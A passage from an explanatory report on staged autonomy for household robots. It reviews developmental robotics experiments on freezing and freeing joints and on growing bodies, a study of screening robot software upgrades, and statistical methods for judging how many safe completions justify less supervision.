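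Lee and colleagues described the plateau in general terms. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *A Developmental Learning Approach of Mobile Manipulator via Playing*, gave an exact test for it, which they used on a wheeled robot with two cameras and an arm. If *G*(*i*) is the total excitation after *i* rounds of training, the program lifts the next constraint when

|*G*(*i*) − *G*(*i* − 10)| < 0.5 and *G*(*i*) < 0.02

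The first condition requires excitation to have changed little over the last ten rounds, and the second requires it to be low. With these numbers, the first condition is nearly always met when the second is. If excitation cannot be negative and has fallen below 0.02, the first condition fails only if excitation was above about 0.5 ten rounds earlier. Wu and colleagues chose the numbers empirically and left a theoretical study of them for later. The formula does not include collisions or force.

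The program first improved the robot's vision and then freed the eye joints, followed by the shoulder and elbow, the wrist and gripper, and finally the wheels. This is the opposite of the order for a household robot that starts as a wheeled base and later gains an arm. Locking the wheels limits the danger while the robot learns to use its arm, because people can stay out of reach.

The robot's task was to pick up balls. With the wrist and gripper fixed, the average error in matching what the cameras saw to arm positions fell below 0.05 within 500 rounds. When the wrist and gripper were released, the error rose sharply, then fell slowly to about 0.06. It averaged about 0.07 on 512 test samples. Wu and colleagues considered errors under 0.1 generally good enough. Most of the larger errors occurred when at least two joints were near the end of their range.

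The group also trained the network on all the arm joints from the beginning. The staged version had lower error for the first 2,000 rounds, after which the two versions had similar error. Staging therefore made learning faster but did not produce a much better final result. The comparison counted rounds of training, not arm movements. The staged robot had to collect new samples after its wrist and gripper were released, so staging may not have reduced the amount of physical practice.

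To learn to drive towards a ball, the robot made up to seven random moves in each run. The program kept the run as training data if the ball ended up within reach of the arm. This works on a clear laboratory floor, but it would be unsafe in a room with a crawling baby.

### Four hours with an iCub

Law and colleagues, also at Aberystwyth, tried staged release over a much longer sequence of skills. They used an iCub, a child-sized humanoid built for research, and controlled 15 of its 53 degrees of freedom: three in the eyes, two in the neck, two at the waist and four in each arm. They aimed to reproduce roughly the first five months of an infant's motor development.

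Some constraints imitated an infant's weak muscles. The eyes could move from the start, but the neck stayed locked until eye control passed a threshold. The arms and waist stayed locked until gaze control passed a second threshold. The robot did not learn to use its arms and waist at the same time, because it would have been very hard to tell which movement had caused which effect. Other constraints came from the robot's situation. For instance, it could learn little about its eyes when there was only one thing to look at.

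| Minutes from start | Behaviour that appeared | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Moves eyes towards things | Eyes free from the start |
| 20 | Moves eyes and head together | Good enough eye control |
| 60 | Reaches for things it sees | Good enough gaze control, plus arm training in simulation |
| 120 | Moves at the waist to reach objects | Good enough gaze control, with arm learning paused |
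| 140–170 | Touches repeatedly, points, plays with objects | Earlier skills |
| 210 | Stacks objects | Earlier skills |

The experiment ended after 230 minutes. By then the robot could place its hand within a centimetre of a target, which was accurate enough to grasp objects six to eight centimetres wide. But it was extremely slow, and in one typical reach it touched the target 67 seconds after the target appeared.

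These times leave out the most dangerous part of learning to reach. To avoid harmful movements, Law and colleagues had the arms flail, swipe and make their first inaccurate reaches in a simulator, away from people and furniture. They transferred the skill to the physical robot only when the reaching was accurate. The simulated training had its own timeline of 90 minutes at real-time speed, and the reported total of less than four hours matches the physical timeline alone. We do not know how much a physical arm would have hit if it had gone through the same stages.

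The researchers tested the timing of release in seven one-hour sessions, freeing the neck ten minutes later each time. When the neck was free from the start, the program could not learn correct head movements until it had partly learned to control the eyes, and learning was slower overall. It learned most about the head when the researchers freed the neck after 10 to 20 minutes. Freeing it later left too little of the hour for practice.

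The researchers also tried giving the robot a single stationary target. Eye learning levelled off when the program could direct the eyes to only about half of the visual space. Freeing the neck made the target appear in new parts of the image, and coverage rose to around 80%. Learning had levelled off earlier because the robot had too little to look at, even though it still had much to learn about its eyes. A household robot that practised in a tidy, empty kitchen might plateau in the same way without ever encountering a trailing cable.

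Early stages also helped with later ones. In the simulator, an arm first moved around for ten minutes inside a simple model of the womb, and the program stored the positions in which it touched the wall. Later the robot looked at its hand in those positions and learned which small joint movements sent it in which direction. Law and colleagues compared this with two other training methods of equal length by having the robot reach for 24 targets:

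- With the womb data and the hand-watching, the hand travelled on average 7.5% further than a straight line.
- With hand-watching alone, it travelled 49.5% further.
- With neither, it travelled 79.5% further.

For a target 40 centimetres away, these figures correspond to paths of 43, 60 and 72 centimetres. This is the study's most relevant result for safety, because a hand on a shorter path has fewer chances to hit something. Law and colleagues wanted direct paths partly for that reason, but they measured path length and did not count collisions.

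Staging had its largest effect on the number of schemas the program stored. Each schema records an action, the situation beforehand and the result. A simulated robot that could generalize but had no stages produced 19,244 schemas while learning to touch objects within reach and point to the others, because every combination of events and things in view could create one. With stages added, it produced 227.

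These results are good evidence that staging helped this robot learn. But they come from one laboratory and from a learning program designed to grow in stages, so other programs might benefit less. Law and colleagues acknowledged that the influence of the surroundings makes their data hard to replicate precisely. The group kept working with the iCub, and Shaw and Lee (2016), in *Emergence of stages for the development of body schemas*, reported experiments with schedules for lifting constraints that matched the robot's progress to infant timelines. However, *Physical AI* found that the field as a whole has been slow to move beyond short, separate demonstrations.

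It is also unclear how much the benefit carries over to robots that run foundation models, since a pretrained policy may already coordinate all the joints. The owner of such a robot might still lock joints for safety, but could not cite the iCub's faster learning as a reason.

### Freezing joints a second time

Bernstein's account suggests a one-way path from frozen joints to free ones. Max Lungarella and Luc Berthouze tested it on a small humanoid robot that learned to swing like a pendulum, and their early experiments supported it. Starting with fewer degrees of freedom let the robot explore more efficiently. It also left fewer stable patterns of movement, which then guided the coordination of the joints freed later, though it did not necessarily produce the best swinging.

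Lungarella and Berthouze (2002), in *Adaptivity through alternate freeing and freezing of degrees of freedom*, found that releasing the joints progressively was not enough for the robot to cope with disturbances, and that it also had to freeze some joints again and then free them. In *Motor skill acquisition under environmental perturbations* (2004), Berthouze and Lungarella introduced a nonlinear coupling between the robot and its surroundings and kept the other conditions the same. Alternating between freezing and freeing then gave the best performance, whereas a single round had been best without the coupling. They suggested that a disturbance may trigger refreezing when it makes the task harder or pushes the body out of a stable posture.

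The 2004 result comes from one robot on one task, which is a narrow basis for a general rule, but it has some support from elsewhere. According to the notes accompanying the paper, researchers at Imperial College London replicated the result, and a study of human learners by Hong and Newell (2006) confirmed the paper's prediction. The result also matters for LCAS, which normally moves only forwards through its stages. Law and colleagues thought that the iCub's arms and waist could take turns learning, with constraints applied and lifted repeatedly, but in their main experiment each stage led to the next.

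Refreezing restricted the swinging robot's movements so that it could learn to handle a harder situation, not because it had become less safe. If a household robot starts dropping cups after the family lays a thick carpet, locking its wrist for a week might be the quickest way to make it reliable again. A manager who treats every such restriction as a demotion or a failure will be tempted to leave the wrist free.

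### When learning levels off

The gates in these experiments depended on how well the robot had learned or how little it had left to discover, whereas those proposed for care homes and households depend on interventions and injuries. A robot could easily pass the first kind of gate and fail the second. Suppose an arm under LCAS knocks against the table leg on every tenth reach. The first knock is a new sensation, so excitation is high and the program repeats the movement. After enough knocks the sensation is familiar, excitation falls, and the robot moves closer to its next release.

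If the robot hits a person's shin instead of a table leg, both parts of this process are bad, because the program first makes the robot more likely to repeat the collision and then stops registering it as novel. A separate force limit could stop the arm in either case, but it would have to work independently of the novelty signal.

Safe behaviour doesn't guarantee promotion either. A robot that never hurts anyone might keep finding new things in a busy home, so its excitation might never fall far enough for Wu and colleagues' formula to unlock its wrist.

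Some developmental roboticists have wanted robots to verify their own knowledge. In *Some Basic Principles of Developmental Robotics* (2009), Alexander Stoytchev adopted a verification principle from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which holds that an AI system can create and maintain knowledge only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself. A robot that estimates a cup is 30 centimetres away can test the estimate by reaching for the cup. If the robot cannot check, a programmer has to correct every mistake by hand, which becomes impossible as the robot learns more.

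The iCub did some checking of this sort. Eighteen seconds into one session, it touched a green object for the first time. By 50 seconds it had formed a general schema for touching an object of any colour at any location, and it tested the schema by repeating the action. Law and colleagues had set the requirements for generalizing to a minimum to make learning fast. Through repetition, the robot could confirm that its hand reached the object and felt something, but not discover that some objects are hot or belong to someone else.

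A robot also cannot safely verify everything that matters. To find out for itself whether a certain push bruises a child, it would have to push a child. People can instead test the push on a padded dummy with force sensors, decide in advance how much force is too much, and look for harm that the robot has no sensor for. Even a robot that is very good at checking its own predictions therefore needs outside testing.

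Outside testers would also have to test how skills combine. About three and a half minutes into the same session, the iCub tried a pressing action while still holding the object. Pressing and grasping were separate skills, and the program combined them because pressing had become the most exciting option. Law and colleagues saw this as an opportunity to learn tool use. Nothing happened in this case, but in a kitchen the object might be a knife. A gate that approves grasping and pressing separately would miss the combination.

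A plateau can still help testers decide when to run the safety test. The results are more likely to hold once learning has levelled off, at least until the next release, because a robot that is learning fast may behave differently an hour later. Wu and colleagues' robot was much less accurate just after its wrist and gripper came free than just before. People should therefore stay out of reach when a joint comes free, and testers should repeat their measurements after the error has settled.

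## Experiments that add body parts, tools and skills

A robot with a locked elbow already carries the weight of its forearm, so unlocking the elbow changes its body far less than adding a new arm would. Researchers have studied adding body parts mostly in simulation. Bongard (2011), in *Morphological change in machines accelerates the evolution of robust behavior*, wrote that no robot had yet grown new structure while moving, partly for technological reasons and partly because nobody knew whether it would help. *How morphological development can guide evolution* (2017), by Kriegman, Cheney and Bongard, mentions only four reports of simulated robots whose bodies changed while they were behaving.

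### Simulated robots that grew legs

Bongard's simulated robots began each test without legs, wriggling along the ground, and grew four or six legs as they moved. They had to reach a light 20 metres away. The light was straight ahead in the easiest version and 45 degrees to the left in the hardest, where the robot had to turn without losing its balance.

A neural network controlled the joints, and a program improved it by artificial evolution. The program started with 400 random networks, tested each in a robot for a fixed time, discarded many of the worst and replaced them with slightly altered copies of the rest. Whenever a network got its robot to the light, the program moved to the next phase, in which the legs grew faster. The legs grew throughout the test in the first phase, reached full size after two-thirds of the test in the second, and after one-third in the third. In the last phase,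 they were full-sized from the start.

Four comparison groups also had to finish with an upright, legged robot:

- The first had upright legs throughout.
- The second had legs that lay flat in the first phase and pointed 30 degrees further down in each later phase, but kept the same angle during each test.
- The third had legs from the start and rose from lying to standing during each test, sooner in each phase.
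- The fourth had no legs in the first phase, then legs of one-third, two-thirds and full length, which stayed the same during each test.

Bongard ran 100 trials for each combination of two bodies, five schemes and five light positions, for a total of 5,000. Six-legged robots that grew their legs while moving succeeded significantly sooner than the first group at all five light positions. Four-legged robots did so only at the hardest position.

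The fourth group took longer than robots that had legs from the beginning. Each new phase gave its networks a body they had never controlled, and the same motor commands produced different sensor readings. Performance fell sharply, and the program needed many generations to restore it. The networks in the growing robots had already worked in every intermediate shape, so each change of schedule disturbed them less. Bongard checked this explanation with other growth schedules. Robots that experienced the adult body during the first phase did well, while those that spent that whole phase without legs did badly.

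Household schemes for staged autonomy are more like the fourth group, because the robot works for months with one body before somebody switches it off and fits an arm. In Bongard's experiment, practising with simpler bodies and switching abruptly from one to the next was slower overall than starting with the final body.

Gradual growth probably helped because it postponed part of the problem. In these networks, a robot with *m* joints has 2*m*² + 7*m* adjustable numbers, which comes to 270 for the four-legged robot's ten joints and 624 for the six-legged robot's 16. While the legs were missing or short, only the spine joints mattered much. Bongard told New Atlas that evolution could solve movement first and tackle balance later.

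Bongard also retested each successful network 100 times while giving its robot small random pushes. Networks that had evolved in changing bodies lost less of their performance, perhaps because they had evolved with a wider range of relationships between movement and sensation. This is the experiment's closest result to a safety finding, since a robot that keeps its course when bumped is less likely to fall on someone. But Bongard measured how far the robots got towards the light, not how often they fell or hit things.

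In a much smaller physical test, Bongard built a four-legged robot that walked while rising from its belly to its feet. According to RobAid's *Evolutive morphological change of robots enhances their capabilities*, the robot was made of Lego and had a brace on its front and back legs that gradually tilted it upright. Once it had a working gait, it could walk the same way in a fixed standing position without the extra motors. The robot had all its legs from the start, so the test showed that such a gait can work on real hardware, not that a physical robot benefits from growing new parts.

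### Growth at the wrong speed

Naya-Varela, Faina and Duro (2020), in *An Experiment in Morphological Development for Learning ANN Based Controllers*, tried a simpler kind of growth. Their simulated robot always had four legs, which lengthened from 10 to 17.5 centimetres over the first generations of evolution. A program evolved 50 controllers at a time for 300 generations and scored each one by how far the robot walked in three seconds.

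Robots whose legs grew over the generations walked significantly further than robots that had full-length legs from the start, but only if growth ended at generation 60, 80 or 100. Growth that ended at generation 20, 40 or 120 gave no significant gain. The researchers suspected that the controller could not adapt quickly enough to fast growth, and that slow growth let it settle into a mediocre solution. The best robot that stopped growing at generation 60 covered 2.14 metres, against 1.78 metres for the best one that never grew.

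Most of this advantage appeared after the legs had finished growing. The growing robots were not yet significantly better when their legs reached full length, so a comparison at that point would have made growth look useless. The researchers also tried gradually widening the range of the joints, which is closer to what laboratories do when they release existing joints, but this gave no significant gain at any speed.

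Naya-Varela, Faina and Duro then repeated the leg-growth experiment with more runs, and added robots with six and eight legs (*Some Experiments on the influence of Problem Hardness in Morphological Development*, 2020).

| Robot | Runs per condition | Final generation of growth, where the gain was significant |
|---|---|---|
| Four legs, first study | 20 | 60, 80 or 100 |
| Four legs, second study | 30 | 60 or 80 |
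| Six legs | 30 | 20 |
| Eight legs | 30 | None |

Naya-Varela and colleagues concluded that growth helps more when walking is harder to learn, as it is for robots with fewer legs, which fall over more easily. Bongard found the opposite pattern, with more consistent gains for six legs than for four. His six-legged robot had many more parameters to adjust, and his task was different, so the two results may be compatible. But they are not enough to predict whether a particular household robot would learn better by starting without its arm.

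The evidence is also weaker than it appears in the table. The researchers compared six growth rates with the same reference robots, and making six comparisons raises the probability of getting a "significant" result by chance. If we divide the usual 5% threshold by six to allow for this, only growth to generation 60 in the four-legged robot is still significant, though it is in both studies.

Unlike Bongard, Naya-Varela and colleagues found no gain in robustness. They changed the length of the adult legs or the range of the joints by 5% or 10%, without letting the controllers adapt. Controllers from growing robots lost about as much performance as the others, and nearly all the median scores stayed between 80% and 100% of the original. A change much smaller than a new limb can therefore reduce a walking robot's performance by up to a fifth.

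A robot with a new body needs time to adapt. *Scalable Co-Optimization of Morphology and Control in Embodied Machines* (2017) describes a form of artificial evolution that reduces competition for recently changed robots, so that their controllers can readjust before the program discards them. The changed robots tend to end up significantly better than their predecessors. This leniency is harmless in a simulator, but in a kitchen, the owner of a newly changed robot should set tighter limits on its speed and force until it has adapted, and be patient if it is slow to clear the table.

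### An old safety record after a new arm

If each joint can take ten positions, adding five joints to a two-jointed robot raises the number of configurations from 100 to 10 million. A tester who checked one per second would finish testing the original robot in under two minutes but would need 116 days for the seven-jointed one. Each old configuration now has 100,000 versions, one for each combination of positions of the five new joints.

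This count exaggerates the work, because neighbouring configurations usually behave alike and one calculation can cover many of them. If the motors cannot exceed a certain force, for example, nobody has to measure the force in ten million positions. The owner can also keep old evidence useful by locking the new arm in a folded position whenever the robot drives. The robot then has only 100 configurations again, although it is heavier than before.

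The extra weight affects braking and balance. Suppose the wheeled household robot weighs 20 kilograms and its brakes apply a force of 60 newtons. It slows at 3 metres per second squared and stops from half a metre per second in about 4 centimetres. A robot starts to tip forwards if its deceleration exceeds

*a* = *g* × *b* / *h*

where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared, *b* is the horizontal distance from the centre of mass back from the front wheels, and *h* is the height of the centre of mass. If *b* is 15 centimetres and *h* is 10, the limit is nearly 15 metres per second squared, far more than the brakes can produce.

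The owner now fits a 5-kilogram arm and extends it forwards, which puts the arm's centre of mass 60 centimetres high and 30 centimetres in front of the wheels. The whole robot now has a *b* of 6 centimetres and an *h* of 20 centimetres, so the limit falls to 2.9. The same brakes slow the heavier robot at 2.4, so it needs about 5 centimetres to stop but stays upright. If the arm then holds a 2-kilogram kettle at the same height, 60 centimetres in front of the wheels, the limit falls to about 0.5, and an emergency stop would tip the robot and the boiling water forwards.

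The brakes have not changed, so evidence about their force, response time and failure rate may well still apply. But the old stopping distances are wrong, and braking hard is no longer always safe.

| Evidence from the robot without an arm | Value once the arm is on |
|---|---|
| Response time of the stop button | Holds for the wheels if their wiring and software are the same; the arm needs its own test |
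| Braking force | Holds |
| Stopping distance and balance | Test again with the arm folded, extended and loaded |
| Camera's detection of people | Holds only where the arm cannot block the view |
| Map of the home | Holds for walls and doors, but not for the space the robot needs to turn |
| Driving record | Supports driving with the arm folded and locked, after new checks on balance |
| Safe speeds and forces for touching people | Calculate and test again for every new part that could touch someone |

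Learned behaviour needs extra caution because a controller learns what its commands do in a particular body. Hoffmann and Pfeifer (2018), in *Robots as powerful allies for the study of embodied cognition*, gave the example of reaching for a cup. If the arm's shape and muscles change, the same motor signal no longer produces a successful grasp.

The effects of a change may also appear far from the new part. Hoffmann and Pfeifer described experiments that measured how well each motor signal in a four-legged robot, Puppy, predicted later sensor readings. The motors had the strongest effect on their own hip joints, but the hind-leg motors also affected the front knees. The pattern changed when the robot ran with a particular gait instead of moving at random. A tester who examined only the new arm, or moved it only at random, could therefore miss a problem.

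### Tools as temporary limbs

A tool changes the length and weight of an arm while the robot holds it. If a robot with a 60-centimetre arm holds a 30-centimetre stick in line with the arm and turns its shoulder at the same speed as before, the tip of the stick moves 50% faster than the hand did, and the robot can reach more than three times the volume. But the same turning force at the shoulder produces a third less force at the tip. The shoulder's maximum push, measured without the stick, is therefore still a safe estimate if the stick is blunt, but the old speed limit and standing distance are no longer safe.

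A kitchen robot may change tools many times an hour, so engineers can't spend weeks testing each change as they can with a new limb. It would be more practical to test a list of tools in advance, set limits for each and prevent the robot from using any others. Evidence from one tool could also count toward similar ones. Engineers can infer a fair amount about a rubber spatula from a good record with a wooden spoon of the same length and weight, but very little about a knife.

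This arrangement depends on the robot correctly identifying the tool it is holding. A robot that mistakes a knife for a spatula will apply the spatula's limits. Making each tool fit only its correct holder would be safer than relying on a camera to identify it.

### Upgrading a skill without changing the body

New software can also make old evidence misleading. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a grasping program whose new version succeeds more often but grips 40% harder and skips a check of the gripper's alignment. Every grip stays below the hard limit on force, so a program that checks individual actions finds nothing wrong. But abnormal events become more frequent, and the robot recovers less well because its recovery routine relied on the skipped check.

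Qin and colleagues proposed comparing each new version of a skill with the old one in four respects:

- whether the rest of the robot's software can still use it
- whether the existing safety rules cover everything it may do
- whether it behaves acceptably, as measured by success, time, retries, rule violations, abnormal events and recoveries
- whether the robot can still stop safely and return to the previous version

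If a version passes, it runs in an isolated simulation and then in "shadow" mode, where it receives the same inputs as the working version but does not control the robot. If people activate it, a program keeps monitoring it and can restore the old version.

Qin and colleagues used a simulated arm that grasped, aligned and placed objects. For each of these three skills, they made six good upgrades and eight faulty ones, 42 in total. The first screen accepted all 18 good upgrades, but it also accepted six of the 24 faulty ones, a false-acceptance rate of 25%. The researchers reported that later stages caught those six.

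They then compared three policies in 15 runs, each with six rounds of upgrades.

| Result in the final round | No upgrades | Unscreened upgrades | Screened upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Activated versions that led to unsafe behaviour | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Episodes that broke or nearly broke a rule | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

Screening significantly reduced unsafe activations and rule violations compared with unscreened upgrades. The spread reported for the 60% figure is what we would expect if nine of the 15 runs ended with an unsafe version. The difference from zero is large but comes from very few runs.

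Qin and colleagues found that unscreened upgrades raised average task success by 7.4 percentage points over no upgrades, while screened ones raised it by 1.9, about a quarter as much. These averages don't support their claim that screening preserved most of the benefit. Both figures are uncertain because success varied a lot between runs.

Screening may reject even more good upgrades when a robot works near people. In another test, the researchers applied three sets of rules, the strictest of them for a robot that shares its space with humans. All three stopped every faulty upgrade, so the "false accept rate" should have been zero. But the reported rate rose from 54.4% under the loosest rules to 64.4% under the strictest. The researchers attributed the rise to stricter rules rejecting some good upgrades, so the figures are probably false rejection rates. They also correspond to whole numbers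 out of 90, the number of good upgrades in five runs. If so, the strictest rules rejected 58 of the 90.

Shadow mode revealed 40% of the problems that the researchers detected before activation, including repeated failed attempts that the isolated simulation had missed. It would be less informative on a physical robot, because two programs cannot control one arm at the same time. The shadow version would receive sensor data about the cup that the working version was holding, but the data would not show what would have happened with a firmer grip.

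The zero in the table may make returning to the old version look more reliable than it was. The researchers disturbed activated upgrades with sensor noise, delayed motors and unfamiliar arrangements of objects, then tried to restore the previous version 48 times in each of five runs. They succeeded in 79.6% of attempts. A physical robot would probably do worse, because the simulator can restore an earlier state instantly, whereas a real arm first has to put down whatever it is holding and move away from people. Restoring the old software also does not repair anything the robot has already broken.

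These experiments fall short of a test on a physical robot. The researchers planted the faults themselves and designed them to violate what their checks measured. The 24 faulty upgrades were eight designs applied to three skills, with the same scores for each skill. No design failed the recovery check in the published sample scores, so we learn little from the screening result about whether that check works.

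It is also unclear how much physics the experiments simulated. Qin and colleagues said they used PyBullet, a physics simulator, but reported that a full run of the main comparison took 89 milliseconds in a "simulated environment", while checking a single upgrade in PyBullet took 2 to 5 seconds. Some of the results may therefore come from a much simpler simulation. They acknowledged the lack of physical tests and proposed a small trial on a real robot as a next step.

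Robot foundation models make this kind of screening harder. Qin and colleagues mention Open X-Embodiment, a project that demonstrated the transfer of skills across 22 kinds of robot. This is useful evidence of capability, but a policy's collision record on one arm depends on that arm's weight, speed and grip, and would need checking again on another. When one model controls everything, there is no separate grasping module to replace, so Qin and colleagues would treat each new version of the whole model as an upgrade. An attempt to improve grasping could also change how the robot drives, and testers would have to check both.

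The screening method is also hard to apply to new limbs, because its behavioural check compares a new version with an old one, and a robot that has never had an arm has no grasping record. The owner would instead have to decide in advance how many dropped cups, hard contacts and failed stops are acceptable. Going back to the previous version would be simple, since someone could unbolt the arm.

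## How many safe completions justify the next stage

If a household robot clears the table 1,000 times without hurting anyone, its owner may want to stop supervising it. Whether the record justifies this depends on how rare accidents must be, how much the owner knew about the robot beforehand, and how closely its future work will resemble its past work. Probability theory can quantify these factors, and for serious accidents the required number of safe completions is discouragingly large.

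### The limit from a clean record

Suppose a robot has the same probability *p* of failing at every task, and one result does not affect another. The probability that it completes *n* tasks in a row without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A robot that fails once in 1,000 tasks on average has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 without a failure, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence that its failure rate is any lower. Testers usually reject a failure rate only if it would produce a clean record at most 5% of the time. The limit is therefore the solution of

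(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

At 95% confidence, 100 trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3%, and 1,000 rule out rates above about 0.3%. To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the robot needs 2,995 trials without a failure. A robot that clears a family's table three times a day would take more than two and a half years to complete them. If it fails once along the way, it needs about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim.

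The same calculation shows why developers can't prove that driverless cars are safe just by driving them. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, uses the 2013 death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles, as its benchmark. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

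This is the most favourable case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock calculated that testers would need to observe about 96 deaths to estimate the actual death rate to within 20%. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are easier to study because they are more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers. Similarly, the owner of a household robot can learn fairly quickly how often it drops cups, but not how often it would cause a serious burn.

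Here, 95% confidence means that a car with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of producing such a good record. As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, this is not the same as a 95% probability that the car is safe.

### The 400-hour gate

Eide and Holt proposed a gate for care-home robots that allows one intervention in 400 supervised hours. But a robot's intervention rate over 400 hours can be much higher or lower than its long-run rate.

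If interventions occur independently at a steady rate and we expect *m* of them in 400 hours, the probability of having none or one is

*e*⁻ᵐ(1 + *m*)

This gives the chance of meeting the condition on interventions:

| True interventions per 100 hours | Expected in 400 hours | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 94% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 41% |
| 1 | 4 | 9% |
| 2 | 8 | 0.3% |

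The gate stops most robots that perform very poorly, but it is bad at distinguishing a robot that meets the limit from one that needs twice as many interventions. One intervention in 400 hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 1.19 per 100 hours, nearly five times the limit. The gate also rejects about a quarter of robots whose true rate equals the limit.

To show with 95% confidence that its true intervention rate is below 0.25 per 100 hours, a robot would need about 1,200 hours with no interventions or 1,900 hours with one. A family that supervised its robot for half an hour a day would need more than six years to reach 1,200 hours. Requiring 1,200 hours without an intervention would also reject many good robots. A robot with a true rate of 0.1 per 100 hours, well within the limit, has only a 30% chance of passing.

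Repeated attempts make the gate weaker. Eide and Holt require the robot to meet the conditions over "a continuous assessment window". If a new window can start after each failed assessment, a robot with a true rate of 1 per 100 hours has a 38% chance of passing at least once in five separate attempts. A manager who searches a long record for the best 400-hour stretch would give it even more chances.

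Monitoring after promotion helps because a robot that passed by luck will probably do worse in its next 400 hours and lose its promotion. But this works only if people notice the problems. A promoted robot works with less supervision, so its recorded intervention rate may fall simply because nobody is there to intervene.

Showing with 95% confidence that a robot uses the fallback procedure correctly at least 98% of the time, as required, takes 149 fallbacks without an error, or 236 with one. If only the observed rate counted, a robot that mishandled one of 50 fallbacks would pass, even though its true error rate could be as high as 9%.

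A good robot may not encounter enough problems for this test. The fallback procedure ends with the robot waiting for a person to help, which might count as an intervention if the robot caused the problem. If so, a robot that passes the intervention test in 400 hours would have at most one such fallback. Testers could collect the other 148 by blocking corridors, hiding objects and disconnecting sensors, though these staged problems might be easier than real ones.

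The condition on injuries provides the least statistical evidence. Even a robot with no injuries or near misses in 400 hours could, at 95% confidence, have a true rate as high as one every 134 hours, or about 22 a year if it worked eight hours every day. It would probably do much better, but the evidence for that would have to come from its design, its force limits or experience with similar machines.

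### Counting what people already know

The interpretation of a pass should also depend on what people knew about the robot before the trial. Suppose half the robots entering the 400-hour trial have a true rate of 0.1 interventions per 100 hours and the other half have a rate of 1 per 100 hours. About 9% of the robots that pass will have the higher rate. If nine out of ten entrants have the higher rate instead, they will make up nearly half of those that pass the same trial.

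Bayesian inference starts with a prior probability, which describes what people believe before the trial, and updates it with the results. But a full calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify all of those numbers. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only one or two beliefs from an assessor, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below a certain value. It then gives the most pessimistic conclusion compatible with those beliefs and the trial results.

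Such a prior can considerably shorten the test a driverless car needs. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives the example of an assessor who is already 90% sure that a car's death rate is 100 times lower than the human benchmark. That assessor needs 69 million fatality-free miles, instead of 275 million, to be 95% sure that the car meets the benchmark. The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 and needs odds of 19 to 1, so the driving only has to roughly double the odds. But 69 million miles is still a lot, and most of the final confidence comes from what the assessor believed before the test.

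### Confidence bootstrapping

Bishop and colleagues proposed a more practical question for the early stages: how likely is the system to complete a limited amount of further work without a mishap? If the probability is high enough, people let it do that work. If it remains safe, its longer record supports a larger step. Bishop and colleagues call this confidence bootstrapping.

Let *P* be the prior probability that the robot has no dangerous fault. If it has none, it will never cause this kind of mishap. If it has one, it fails with some unknown probability *q* at each task. After *n* safe tasks, the probability that the next *m* will also be safe is

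*R* = [*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ]

The top of the fraction is the probability of completing all *n* + *m* tasks safely, and the bottom is the probability of completing the first *n* safely. Since nobody knows *q*, the method uses the value that makes *R* smallest. A fault that often causes failures would probably have caused one already, while an extremely rare fault probably won't cause one in the next *m* tasks. The worst fault is between these extremes, causing a failure about once in 1,400 tasks if *P* is 0.9 and both *n* and *m* are 1,000.

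With the same prior of 0.9, the formula gives these results:

| Safe tasks so far | Further tasks | Lowest probability that all will be safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any number | 90% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 92.7% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 97.4% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 99.6% |

These figures depend only on the ratio of *m* to *n*. With a prior of 0.9, a clean record supports 95% confidence in about three times as much further work. Bishop and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in as much work as the robot has already done requires a prior of 0.96, while the same confidence in a fifth as much work requires 0.86.

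Under the 3/*n* limit, 1,000 safe tasks are compatible with a failure rate as high as 0.3%, and a robot with that rate would have only a 5% chance of completing the next 1,000 safely. The Bayesian calculation gives a chance of at least 97.4%, mostly because it starts from a 90% belief that there is no dangerous fault.

Bootstrapping does not remove the original 10% doubt. If one design in ten has a dangerous fault, about one design in ten will cause an accident, provided people use the robots for long enough. Expanding in small steps gives the maker a chance to discover the fault while there are 50 robots in homes instead of 50,000.

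### Adding more robots

Putting more robots into use is another way to extend permission, and a maker can do it too fast. Suppose a clean record supports enough confidence for five times as much further operation. If the fleet stays the same size, one safe year covers the next five. But if the maker adds robots at a steady rate from zero, total operation grows with the square of time, so it reaches six times its one-year amount √6, or about 2.45, years after the start. The safe year then covers only about the next 1.45 years.

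Bishop and colleagues consider a vehicle for a controlled site such as a factory or mine. Five vehicles operate safely for 24 months, giving 120 vehicle-months of experience and enough confidence for another 600. Those 600 vehicle-months would last the five vehicles ten years, but they would last only about ten months if the maker started adding ten vehicles a month. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that extends the period to more than 15 months, which gives people more time to notice a problem.

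*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) uses the same reasoning to explain how regulators can approve a new aircraft. Planes of one type may make 100 million flights or more over their lifetime, but flight tests might cover only about 1,000. Those tests cannot support much confidence in all the later flights, but together with careful inspection of the software, they may support enough confidence in the first six months, when only a few aircraft are in service. Another safe six months then supports operating a larger fleet.

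Rushby and colleagues presented this as a theory of what regulators already do. They proposed asking certifiers how many of 100 approved systems they would expect to ever fail, and checking how many systems already in use had never failed.

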